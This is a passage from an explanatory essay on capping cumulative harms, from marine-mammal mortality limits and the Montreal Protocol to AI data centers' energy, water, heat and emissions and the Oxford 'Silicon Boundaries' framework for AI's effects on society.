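Each term adds some caution. NOAA Fisheries, the agency that makes most of these calculations, uses the low end of the population estimate because the true number is probably at least that large. The recovery factor, which ranges from 0.1 to 1, reserves part of the population's growth for rebuilding and is lowest for the species most at risk. Before 1994 the agency generally waited until it could show that a population was shrinking, which took 17 years for dolphins caught in tuna nets in the eastern Pacific. PBR requires only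 a population estimate and a count of deaths, so it can reveal a problem before surveys show a decline.

The North Atlantic right whale is the hardest case. A stock assessment by NOAA Fisheries (2024) gives a minimum population of 367 and a recovery factor of 0.1, so the limit is 367 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.73 whales a year. The agency estimates that people killed 14.8 a year from 2018 to 2022, about 20 times the limit. Observers detected only 5.45 deaths and serious injuries a year, and the rest were estimated with a statistical model. The agency attributes about 54 of the 74 deaths in that period to fishing gear and 20 to ships. Ships alone killed about four whales a year, more than five times the limit, so ending all entanglements would not have brought deaths within it.

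Exceeding PBR has few automatic consequences. NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions* explains that PBR is neither a cap nor a quota, and that the agency generally does not divide it among sources or countries. When commercial fishing alone exceeds PBR, the law requires a team to plan how to bring those deaths below it within six months. For right whales, politics has delayed action beyond that timetable. The Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Right Whale* (2026) records that the government withdrew a proposal to slow down more vessels in January 2025 and that new fishing rules are not due until 2028. *House votes to extend regulatory pause on lobster fishery* (Noyes, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted to delay protections by another seven years. A Senate committee took up the bill in October, according to Bangor Daily News' *Ted Cruz takes up Maine lobstering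 bill pushed by Susan Collins* (2026).

The whale population has grown slightly since 2020, to about 384, which supporters of the delay can cite. But PBR for an endangered species is meant to allow a recovery, and many bad years would endanger a population this small. The data also lag. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Final 2024 Marine Mammal Stock Assessment Reports*, published in April 2026, generally cover deaths from 2018 through 2022. That delay is tolerable for animals that live for decades, but it would be far too long for a technology that changes every few months.

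### Four ways to divide the same cap

A sharing rule sets each user's share of a cap. The most common rules divide the cap equally per person or according to past use, economic value or need.

Suppose the three sewage plants on the imaginary lake serve Oldtown, Midtown and Newtown, and together may discharge 40 kilograms of phosphorus a day. Newtown has grown quickly and has as many residents as Oldtown, but most Newtown residents still have no sewer connection, so its plant discharges very little. Each row of the table divides the 40 kilograms in proportion to the figures in its second column, listed in the order Oldtown, Midtown, Newtown.

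| Sharing rule | Figures used | Oldtown | Midtown | Newtown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 40, 18 and 2 kg a day | 26.7 | 12 | 1.3 |
| Economic value | Output of $6, $3 and $1 billion | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Equal per person | 100,000, 50,000 and 100,000 residents | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Need | 10,000, 10,000 and 60,000 people without sewers | 5 | 5 | 30 |

Newtown's share ranges from 1.3 kilograms to 30, although the lake and the cap are the same in every row. Under the past-use rule, Newtown has to cut its small discharge by a third, just like the towns that caused the problem, and it can hardly connect anyone new. If each town insists on the rule that suits it best, their claims total 26.7 + 12 + 30 = 68.7 kilograms, which is more than they discharge now. The Paris Agreement has a similar weakness, because each government can judge its own target by whichever idea of fairness favors it most.

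Regulators often favor dividing a limit by past use because this disrupts existing users least, and those users have the power to block a cap. But it rewards whoever polluted most, and people who expect the rule have a reason to pollute more before it takes effect. Equal shares per person are the simplest to defend in principle, although they ignore differences in climate and in what people have already used. Dividing by economic value puts the allowance where it produces the most income, which usually means giving more to those who are already rich. Dividing by need has a strong moral case, but somebody has to decide what counts as a need, and every applicant will claim to have one.

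Trading makes the choice of sharing rule somewhat less contentious. If Newtown received 30 kilograms and could sell what it didn't use, Oldtown could buy enough to keep its plant running while it installed better equipment. The sharing rule would then mainly determine who pays whom. In the 1990s, the United States handed out most permits for sulfur dioxide from power stations for free, based on past fuel use, and let companies trade them. Trading works less well when location matters, because selling permits from one end of a lake to the other can leave one bay badly polluted.

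If the carbon budget of 150 Gt were divided equally, each of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would get about 18 tonnes to cover all future emissions. The average American emits around 14 tonnes a year from fossil fuels and would use up that share in about 15 months. The average Indian emits a little over 2 tonnes a year and would take about eight years. India's fossil emissions are projected to grow by 4.4 percent in 2026, so a rule based on past use would restrict the country just as its economy expands. A cap on AI based on past use would create the same difficulty for any country or company that came late to AI.

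Researchers who "downscale" planetary boundaries calculate a share for one country, region or industry, and they have found the same spread. In *Is Europe living within the limits of our planet?* (2020), the European Environment Agency and Switzerland's environment office used several ideas of fairness to calculate Europe's share of the global limits, which ranged from under 3 percent to about 21 percent, with a median of 7.3 percent. At the median, Europe exceeded its limit for nitrogen by a factor of 3.3, for phosphorus by 2 and for land by 1.8. A share of 21 percent, nearly three times the median, would put Europe within its limits for phosphorus and land but not for nitrogen.

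The choice of rule therefore matters most for users near the middle. Very heavy users exceed their share under almost any rule and very light users almost never do, but those in between can find a rule that puts them within their share. Rules that count past emissions are harsher on countries that industrialized early. The anthropologist Jason Hickel (2020) divided the emissions compatible with the 350 ppm boundary equally per person over the whole period since 1850, and found that the United States was responsible for 40 percent of the excess by 2015, while India and China were still within their shares. Critics reply that people in 1900 didn't know that CO2 was a problem and that their descendants can't undo the emissions. That is a fair argument about blame, but the descendants did inherit the wealth, and little of the budget was left for countries that industrialized later.

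These studies can't identify the correct rule for dividing a global limit, but they can show negotiators how much each share depends on the rule chosen. The shares vary so widely between rules that arguing over small differences in the limit itself is often a distraction.

### Why project reviews miss the total

Most countries have no cap for most kinds of environmental damage. Instead, they require a developer to study the effects of a dam, mine or road before the government approves it. The part that deals with other projects is called a cumulative-effects assessment. For more than four decades, with a short break, US federal regulations required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions. The government withdrew the regulations in 2025.

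In practice these assessments often achieve little. The Canadian researchers Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig argued in 2006, in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, that a review of one project is the wrong place to assess cumulative effects. The developer writing the study knows little about competitors' plans and has no control over them, and the official reading it can approve or reject only the project under review. Without a limit on the total, neither has anything to compare the combined effects with, and the study usually concludes that the project adds a small amount to a large existing problem. That conclusion is normally correct, so the official approves the project and then approves later ones for the same reason.

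The baseline makes this worse because reviewers compare a project with conditions at the time of the application, which already include the damage from every earlier approval. Suppose a series of developments each destroy 5 percent of what remains of a 1,000-hectare wetland. The first takes 50 hectares and the twentieth only 19, so the later projects look less harmful. Reviewers record a loss of 5 percent each time, but after 20 developments only 358 hectares are left (1,000 × 0.95²⁰), a total loss of 64 percent.

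In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a human version of this, which he called "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, so it measures the decline from a lower starting point than the generation before. For right whales, the starting point determines whether the population appears to have recovered or declined. NOAA Fisheries' estimate of 372 whales in 2023 is a recovery from 1935, when there may have been fewer than 100, but it is 23 percent lower than in 2011 and only 2 to 4 percent of the population before whaling.

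The case for keeping project reviews narrow is that they can take years and that it seems unreasonable to make the builder of one railway analyze an entire industry. The US Supreme Court took roughly this view in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). It ruled that the agency reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah, intended mainly to carry crude oil, did not have to assess the drilling and refining at either end of the line, because those were separate projects. The ruling makes reviews quicker, but it also lets them leave out the combined impact of separate projects, which often nobody else is responsible for assessing.

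British Columbia approved wells, roads, pipelines and logging in the territory of the Blueberry River First Nations one at a time. Each approval was reasonable on its own, but together they left more than four-fifths of the land within 500 meters of an industrial disturbance. In 2021 the provincial supreme court ruled that the combined effect had breached the treaty that protects the nation's right to hunt, fish and trap there. The court also found that the province had no adequate process for considering cumulative effects. Two years later, after most of the damage had been done, the province and the nation agreed to cap new disturbance from oil and gas at 750 hectares a year.

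### Why the limit on ozone-depleting gases held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a global cap that worked. Industrialized countries at first agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. Scientific evidence soon showed that this was too weak, so governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992, when they moved the complete phase-out of CFCs in industrialized countries forward to 1996. Developing countries completed their phase-out by 2010. Production and use of the substances the treaty originally covered have now fallen by about 99 percent.

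The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for industrialized countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The countries that stayed in met their targets for 2008–2012, some by buying credits from abroad. But global fossil CO2 emissions were about 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990, mainly because emissions grew in countries without a limit. Kyoto limited only some emitters, so it did not cap the total emissions that affect the atmosphere.

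Part of the explanation is that only a few dozen companies made CFCs, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. The expected benefits of limiting CFCs also far exceeded the costs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites official American estimates of $21 billion in costs and more than $3.5 trillion in benefits to the United States, chiefly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The country would have gained even by acting alone. For Kyoto, the estimates he used showed costs to the United States far above the benefits.

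Cheap substitutes for CFCs don't fully explain Montreal's success. For many uses, companies had no good substitute in 1987, and the certainty of a shrinking market gave them a reason to develop one. The treaty also had two features that Kyoto lacked. Members agreed to ban trade in the controlled substances with countries that stayed outside, so a government couldn't profit by refusing to join. From 1990, a fund financed by rich countries paid for poorer ones to convert their factories.

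The sharing rule was a compromise that newcomers could accept. Industrialized countries received allowances based on past use, which then shrank to zero. Developing countries, which had used very little, got ten extra years, during which they could increase their use to as much as 0.3 kilograms per person. Allowances based only on past use would have limited India and China to almost nothing. Both countries initially refused to join, but did so after the rich countries promised the fund.

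Finally, outsiders could check the total. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Measurements from South Korea and Japan later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. Inspectors relying on each country's reports would have missed the cheating. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for nitrogen from farms or for most of the effects of AI on society.

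The success has limits. Forster and colleagues estimate that the remaining emissions of ozone-depleting substances were equivalent to 1.4 Gt of CO2 in 2024, and report that the decline has stalled over the past decade. Old refrigerators and foam still leak these substances. Industry also replaced many of the banned gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which barely affect the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Emissions of hydrofluorocarbons and related fluorinated gases were equivalent to 1.7 Gt of CO2 in 2024, more than those of the ozone-depleting substances. Governments added hydrofluorocarbons to the treaty in 2016, almost three decades after the original cap encouraged companies to switch to them.

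## AI's energy, water and heat measured against existing planetary limits

AI already adds to the pressure on several of the nine planetary boundaries. The data centers that run it use electricity, much of it from fossil fuels. They also use water for cooling, and the power stations that supply them use water too. New power plants and mines take up land. The factories that make AI chips use PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, which fall under the novel entities boundary.

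### How large the footprint is

Most published figures cover all data centers, including those that run email, video streaming and company software. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centers' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. The agency expects about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 percent of world electricity demand. The United Nations University's *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (UNU-INWEH, 2026) has similar figures of 448 TWh for 2025 and 945 TWh for 2030.

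AI is the fastest-growing part of data centers' electricity use. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for all data centers. The IEA expects use at AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030. Data centers of all kinds caused about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

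AI's share of data centers' resource use is hard to isolate because operators rarely disclose what their machines are doing. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) built an inventory of 9,946 data centers from public records. They found firm evidence of AI at only 181 sites and used a statistical model to identify others by features such as power supply, cooling and equipment density. The method counts all the electricity at a confirmed AI site, even if some of it serves other purposes, and misses AI that runs in ordinary data centers.

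The table compares their results with other estimates. The IEA's *AI and climate change* counts only emissions from electricity, while Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* also counts those from construction and hardware manufacturing. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (2026) covers AI systems worldwide. A forecast that the University of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute contributed to covers AI servers in the United States.

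| Source | What the estimate covers | Year | Emissions (million tonnes of CO2 or equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centers, electricity only | 2024 | 180 |
| Allianz | All data centers, with hardware and construction | 2025 | 286 |
| UNU-INWEH | All data centers, electricity only | 2030 | 399 |
| Xie and colleagues | AI-oriented data centers, electricity only | 2024 | 20.4 |
| *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* | AI systems | 2025 | 32.6–79.7 |
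| Allianz | AI's part of the total | 2025 | 43–60 |
| Xie and colleagues | AI-oriented data centers, electricity only | 2030 | 68.7 |
| Environmental Change Institute | AI servers in the United States | 2030 | 24–44 |

AI alone probably emitted between 20 and 80 million tonnes of CO2 a year in 2024 and 2025. Burning fuel releases about 35,000 million tonnes a year, so AI's share was at most about 0.2 percent. All data centers together account for about half a percent.

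AI's emissions depend heavily on where the computation runs. A kilowatt-hour causes about 7 grams of emissions in Sweden and 554 in Poland, so the same computation can cause almost 80 times as many emissions in Poland. Xie and colleagues expect AI's emissions to rise by 2030 nearly everywhere, and the few places where they don't rise have less than 3 percent of the projected capacity. If electricity grids became cleaner fast enough to reach net zero by 2050, AI-oriented data centers would emit 48.3 million tonnes in 2030 instead of 68.7 million, but even the lower figure is more than twice the 2024 level.

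AI's water footprint was between 312.5 and 764.6 billion liters in 2025, according to *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*. The high end, about 0.76 cubic kilometers, is 0.02 percent of the 4,000 cubic kilometers a year that the original freshwater boundary allowed. The forecast for 2030 is higher, at 731 to 1,125 billion liters in the United States alone. But the current boundary measures how much land has disturbed freshwater conditions rather than how much water people use, so where data centers take their water matters more.

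Cleaner electricity can worsen AI's impact on land. Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) stress in the UN University report that low-carbon electricity doesn't automatically need little water or land. If solar farms supplied all 945 TWh in 2030, at roughly 80 million kilowatt-hours per square kilometer a year, they would cover about 12,000 square kilometers, slightly more than the area of Jamaica. That is equivalent to 0.03 percent of the world's remaining forest area, and most solar farms don't replace forest.

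AI's impact matters even though all of these percentages are small. Dismissing it would repeat the reasoning of reviewers who assess a single mine or road and usually conclude that it adds little to an existing problem. Aviation emits only about 2.5 percent of the world's CO2, yet few people consider it harmless. Humanity has also already crossed the boundaries for climate, land and freshwater, so there is no unused room for a new industry to grow into. AI's contribution to all three is still minor, which is reassuring, but its rapid growth is worrying.

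### How much warming AI could cause

In a report from the University of Oxford's sustainable-finance researchers, Thomä and Caldecott estimate that digital services will add less than 0.1 °C to global warming, though local effects on pollution, water and electricity prices may be significant. They give no calculation, but a rough one supports their warming estimate. At the rate of warming used for the carbon budget, 0.1 °C corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes of CO2. If data centers emitted 399 million tonnes every year from 2030 to 2100, they would emit 28 billion tonnes in total and add a little over 0.01 °C. Their emissions would have to average about eight times that level to add 0.1 °C.

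Some climate models start from much higher emissions because they count all data centers as AI. The economic model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) assigns the AI sector 220 million tonnes of CO2 in 2020, based on estimates for all data centers that range from 38 to 330 million tonnes. Its figure is almost three times the highest estimate in the table for AI alone in 2025, when far more people used AI.

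The larger climate risk comes from how AI might affect the rest of the economy. If AI eventually made the world economy 25 percent bigger, expected warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3 °C to 3.6 °C, according to MIT Sloan (2026). The 0.3 °C increase is more than 20 times the rough estimate of warming from the data centers themselves. A 25 percent gain is a big assumption, though MIT Sloan notes that more optimistic projections exist.

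The IEA expects a milder effect, estimating that economic growth driven by AI would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, because most of the growth would occur in rich countries and in services that need little extra energy. Both institutions conclude that energy and climate policy will matter more than AI. MIT Sloan's researchers think the world could still hold warming below 2 °C with a meaningful carbon price and other measures. If they are right about AI's effect on the economy, a limit on data centers alone would not address most of AI's effect on the climate.

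### Whether AI could save more than it uses

AI can also reduce pressure on the planet. The IEA calculates that well-documented uses, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 percent of the world's final consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what all data centers are likely to use in 2030. The estimate assumes companies overcome the barriers to wider use, and energy companies told the agency their biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills. The IEA also expects AI-driven growth to add 1 to 4 percent to energy demand, which could cancel out the savings.

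The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) calls the technology industry's claims about AI and the climate "a new form of greenwashing". It cites a forecast by Bloomberg's energy analysts that data centers will increase the power sector's emissions by 10 percent over the coming decade. The IEA is far less alarmed, and expects data centers to produce only about 2 percent of that sector's emissions in 2035. But the campaigners and MIT Sloan both make the good point that AI's emissions occur now, whereas most of the promised savings are speculative and would come later. Those savings wouldn't undo the harm from warming in the meantime.

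How beneficial AI appears also depends on how much a study includes. *iDODDLE synthesis report on digitalisation of daily life and climate change* (Wilson, Amanta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on digital technology and found that the narrower a study's boundaries were, the more beneficial the estimated effect. Pérez-Ortiz gives an example from farming. Drones that apply pesticides precisely reduce the chemicals used on each field, so a test of the drone alone would count it as a success. But few small farmers can afford the drones, and they help large farms expand. Large farms tend to grow a single crop, and this kind of farming needs the most pesticide.

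AI could also ease pressure on some planetary boundaries. Farming fixes far more nitrogen than the nitrogen boundary allows. If AI helped farmers use 10 percent less fertilizer without losing any harvest, the benefit to that boundary could be greater than the harm AI's data centers do to any other. However, developers may not work on such problems, and customers for an AI coding assistant are much easier to find.

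### Why efficiency alone doesn't limit the total

Because of the rebound effect, making each product more efficient can increase total consumption, as it may with self-driving cars. Economists call this increase the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

AI is an extreme case of energy efficiency improving while total energy use grows. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten every year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centers consume today. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose by half in 2025. If the energy per task fell tenfold while total use grew 1.5-fold, the amount of work, measured in tasks of a fixed kind,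 grew about 15-fold. Much of this growth came from video generation, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

Only part of this growth was rebound. People also use AI more because it has become better, and would have done so even if each task had stayed as expensive. Both causes present the same difficulty for a regulator who wants to limit total energy use. If an efficiency standard halves the energy per task and the number of tasks then triples, total consumption rises by 50 percent even though every company has obeyed the standard.

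A cap on AI's total energy use prevents efficiency gains from raising that total. If all AI together may use only 100 TWh, halving the energy per task lets people do twice as much useful work within the limit. This is the main argument for a cap over efficiency standards, and it gets stronger the more demand responds to lower costs.

The main objection to capping AI's electricity use, rather than its emissions, is that the cap would treat a data center that runs on coal the same as one that runs on wind. A tonne of CO2 from AI also does as much harm as a tonne from a steelworks, so a cap on carbon from every industry would achieve the same reduction more cheaply. The European Union already has such a cap for power stations and heavy industry. If a new data center there needs more electricity from gas, the power company must get permits from a limited supply, and somebody else has to emit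 less. For carbon, the argument from rebound therefore supports an economy-wide cap. A special limit on AI makes more sense where no such cap exists, as in most of the United States, or for local resources such as water.

### What researchers ask of governments and companies

*The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025) proposed steering AI's development and use toward the stability of the planet. The name comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The Beijer Institute's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* (2025) lists three criteria. First, AI should speed up the change to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it. Second, poorer regions should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and power should not become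 concentrated. Third, AI should strengthen social trust and people's access to reliable information.

The researchers ask governments and the UN to label AI systems as "high" or "unacceptable" risk if they clearly threaten the Earth's stability. They also want governments to direct investment toward projects that protect the planet, and they want companies to report their environmental and social effects and include Earth alignment in their risk assessments.

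The labels would rarely apply to AI's environmental footprint. Even the largest data center produces only a tiny fraction of the world's emissions, so no single system clearly threatens the Earth's stability. Mandatory reporting would be more useful because somebody could add up the reported figures. But none of the three criteria sets a numerical limit, so nobody could say when the total had become too large.

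*Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (Creutzig, Denton and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet Planetary Health*) comes closer to a limit on AI's total impact. It argues that countries should govern AI as a global commons, a shared resource like the atmosphere. It identifies data, energy and computing power as things regulators could act on. These matter for social and safety risks as well as environmental ones, so one rule might reduce several kinds of harm. The paper also calls for limits on AI agents, incentives to make social media algorithms less polarizing, and attention to fairness between countries. Calling AI a commons is debatable, since companies own the chips and models. The comparison works better for what AI uses up, such as the atmosphere's remaining capacity for CO2.

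Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) make the most specific demands in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Germany's society for computer scientists. They want developers to assess a model's whole life cycle before releasing it or deploying it on a large scale. The assessment would weigh social benefits against environmental harm, and independent experts would check the figures so that it doesn't rely on companies' own reports. They also want global rules that keep AI's development within planetary boundaries, which is the only one of these measures that would limit AI's total impact.

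Pérez-Ortiz proposes "planet-centered AI", in which the requirements for developers depend on the problem. Orienting a wind farm's turbines to maximize electricity output is a well-defined task, so normal methods are good enough. A system that shapes land use or conservation needs much more, including continued monitoring and a way to revise it, because its effects spread and people disagree about the goal. She makes the testable claim that AI systems optimized without regard to wider consequences are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it.

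### Waste heat as a tenth boundary

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proposes adding AI to the planetary boundaries framework as a tenth boundary. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and Zhu and Zhu expect demand for computing to grow even faster than exponentially as AI agents hand work to other agents. Their boundary would measure the heat AI adds minus the heat it saves by making the economy more efficient, and would also account for AI's effect on greenhouse warming.

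They support the proposal with a countdown. They assume that the planet is 0.3 °C away from 1.5 °C of warming and that it takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules to warm it by one degree. The heat it can still take up is therefore

0.3 °C × 4.76 × 10²³ J/°C ≈ 1.42 × 10²³ J.

The Earth absorbs more energy from the sun than it sends back into space. This energy imbalance is currently 1.36 watts per square meter, which adds up to 2.19 × 10²² joules a year over the whole planet. Dividing the remaining heat by the yearly gain gives

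1.42 × 10²³ J / 2.19 × 10²² J per year ≈ 6.5 years.

Zhu and Zhu write that this applies even if AI does not grow, and that unrestrained AI could shorten it to between four and five years.

AI's heat is far too small to shorten the countdown from 6.5 years to five. All data centers may use 945 TWh in 2030, which equals 3.4 × 10¹⁸ joules, or 0.016 percent of Earth's yearly energy imbalance. Removing all of that heat would extend the countdown by about nine hours. To shorten the countdown to five years, AI would have to release an average of 6.5 × 10²¹ joules a year, about 1,900 times the heat from all data centers in 2030 and more than ten times the energy humanity now uses.

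Earth's energy imbalance comes mainly from greenhouse gases, which trap heat from the sun. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge this, and call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". But their equation for the imbalance includes only human waste heat, heat from AI and savings from efficiency. It has no separate term for greenhouse gases, so a policy based on it would target waste heat instead of the main cause.

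A data center's carbon emissions also warm the planet much more than its heat does. If producing 945 TWh releases 399 million tonnes of CO2, then by the standard formula for radiative forcing, the gas traps about three times as much heat in its first year as the computers release. Much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries, so over 100 years it traps well over 100 times as much. A limit on waste heat would not count this warming, so it would treat coal-powered and solar-powered data centers alike.

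The countdown's figures also imply that the planet warms by 0.46 °C a decade, but the recent rate of human-caused warming is about 0.27 °C. Zhu and Zhu mistake a boundary for a threshold when they describe 1.5 °C as a point beyond which the global ecosystem collapses. It is a political target that governments chose to limit a rising risk. The date itself isn't alarmist, since the carbon budget for 1.5 °C will run out in less than four years at current emissions.

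Waste heat could matter in the distant future. An example project in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) estimates when AI's heat alone would make the Earth uninhabitable, which it calls "a distant prospect". The planet now emits about 240 watts per square meter as infrared radiation, and at roughly 300 it would begin to lose its water. Data centers would need about 30,000 terawatts of power to add the other 60. They will average about 0.11 terawatts in 2030, so reaching that level would take 18 more doublings, or some 90 years at the pace the IEA expects for this decade.

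A more cautious limit would be 1 watt per square meter, the size of the existing boundary for radiative forcing. Data centers would add that much sooner, after about 12 doublings, or 60 years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) likewise treats energy supply and waste heat as the final limits on AI's expansion, and deliberately leaves out carbon and climate change. That choice is reasonable for planning over centuries, but carbon is the main concern for the coming decades.

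### Limits on data centers so far

Governments have begun to restrict data centers, mostly to protect electricity grids and land. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, when data centers used about 7 percent of its electricity. It lifted the pause in 2022, but capped new capacity and allocated it partly by applicants' energy efficiency and value to the economy. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders. But a limit in one place can move emissions elsewhere. During Singapore's pause, many developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, where electricity comes largely from coal and gas.

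The Netherlands has barred the largest data centers from most of the country since 2022. In Ireland, where data centers use more than a fifth of metered electricity, the grid operator effectively stopped new connections around Dublin. Rules the Irish regulator set in December 2025 require new data centers to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand and, over time, to cover 80 percent of their yearly consumption with renewable electricity from new Irish projects. In the United States, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on new data centers in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project. Texas passed a law that year letting its grid operator cut power to large new users in an emergency.

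Rules that protect the grid can raise emissions, because developers who face waits of years for a connection increasingly build gas-fired power plants on site. The IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Xie and colleagues found that this could undo much of the benefit of cleaner grids. Even in their most favorable climate scenario, the extra emissions from on-site power in the United States exceed those of all AI-oriented data centers in the rest of the world. The IEA recommends faster connections for data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain, which would make on-site gas less attractive.

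Britain already has a legal limit on its total emissions, but the official plan for its 2035 climate target did not factor AI growth into its emissions projections, according to Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*. The energy secretary said that the modeling of overall electricity demand did cover new data centers. Companies have committed money to 71 new data centers that would need around 20 gigawatts, more than half of the country's average demand in 2025.

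In July 2025 the British government forecast that AI would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035. It has since raised its forecast to as much as 123 million tonnes from 2025 to 2035, or 3.4 percent of national emissions, according to *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* (Bambridge, 2026). That averages about 11 million tonnes a year, roughly 80 times the earlier figure for 2035. If Britain is to meet its emissions target, other parts of the economy will have to cut their emissions by that much more, and the government has not said which.

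## Proposed boundaries for AI's effects on society

Researchers have begun to propose boundaries for AI's effects on society, though so far without numbers. Most of the damage that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues fear is social and cannot be measured by electricity or water use. A cap on carbon emissions from data centers, for example, would not help a worker who lost a job to AI or a voter who was deceived by a fabricated video.

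### Silicon Boundaries

In March 2026 the University of Oxford and Theia Finance Labs, a research organization in Berlin, launched a framework modeled on the planetary boundaries. Thomä and Caldecott (2026), in *Understanding, anticipating, and managing the societal instability*, define a Silicon Boundary as the point where AI and related technologies contribute more instability than benefit to society. Past that point, they warn, change may become abrupt and sometimes irreversible. The related technologies include social media, robots and quantum computers, which they group with AI because all depend on computing power.

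They sort the boundaries into nine categories:

| Category | Examples of the harms it covers |
|---|---|
| Information integrity and shared reality | Synthetic media; AI agents posing as people |
| Social cohesion and connectedness | Loneliness; polarization |
| Political stability | Automated propaganda; manipulation aimed at individual voters |
| Economic participation and distribution | Displaced workers; markets that a few companies dominate |
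| Physical and mental health | Addictive design; AI errors in diagnosis |
| Safety, security and the state's monopoly on violence | Autonomous weapons; cyberattacks |
| Financial stability and misallocated capital | Overinvestment in computing; trading programs that all move together |
| Rights, consent and human dignity | Mass surveillance; AI systems that nobody can switch off |
| Environmental sustainability | Data centers' energy and water use; electronic waste |

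Thomä and Caldecott counted more than 30 boundaries in March. The project's website, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, now lists 45, but the framework is still at version 0.1 and none has a value. The researchers write that they are working on thresholds and indicators. According to the launch announcement, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), the work will take three years and include scoring by experts. Experts can rank dangers by scoring them, but they can't use the scores to locate a threshold without evidence of one.

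The framework is aimed largely at investors, and it borrows from an argument about fossil fuels. In 2011 Carbon Tracker, a think tank, calculated that burning the world's proven reserves would release 2,795 billion tonnes of CO2. To have a good chance of staying below 2 °C of warming, people could emit only 565 billion tonnes by 2050. About four-fifths of the reserves would have to stay in the ground, yet investors valued fossil fuel companies as if they would sell everything. Carbon Tracker called this a carbon bubble.

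Thomä and Caldecott suspect that companies plan to build more computing power than society can safely absorb, and they call the excess a "Silicon Bubble". If governments or consumers limit AI to the amount society can absorb, some data centers will lose their value. Morgan Stanley expects companies to spend $2.9 trillion on data centers from 2025 to 2028, and technology companies are worth two to three times as much as the carbon bubble companies were when Carbon Tracker published its argument. Carbon Tracker could calculate the carbon bubble by subtracting one known number from another, but for AI only the planned amount is known, so nobody can calculate the size of the Silicon Bubble or show that it exists.

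Four scenarios describe how the tension might end. They follow a scheme that central banks use for climate change, with the risk to investors on one axis and the risk to society on the other. In "Goldilocks", both risks stay low because the benefits of technology outweigh its harms. In "Luddite", regulation, a consumer backlash and poor profits hold AI back, which protects society but badly hurts the industry. In "Gilded Cage", AI spreads and does serious harm, but technology also contains the political fallout, and society splits into winners and losers. In "Icarus", the harm is so great that it ruins the technology companies as well. The researchers don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Regulation is prominent only in "Luddite", which is odd because they argue elsewhere that good regulation lets society absorb more AI safely.

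Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge that computing differs from carbon. Every tonne of CO2 warms the planet about equally, whereas the same chips can run a propaganda campaign or a search for new drugs. The harm from computing therefore depends on how much there is, what people use it for and how society responds. They also acknowledge that nobody knows at what level the total harm exceeds the benefits. That level may differ between uses, so a society might sensibly restrict computing for personal entertainment while expanding it for health care.

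The framework's first application to a company shows that it is still far from measuring AI's total impact. Caldecott (2026), in *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic directly affects 20 of the 45 boundaries. Its record may ease pressure on four of them and add to pressure on eight, while the evidence is mixed for the other eight. For instance, its refusal to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons counts in its favor, and its heavy advance spending on computing counts against it. These ratings give the direction of each effect but not its size, so adding them up across every AI company would not show whether society was nearing a limit. Caldecott and Thomä found no company figures even for energy, emissions and water, which have standard units.

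### Breaking even is a poor safety limit

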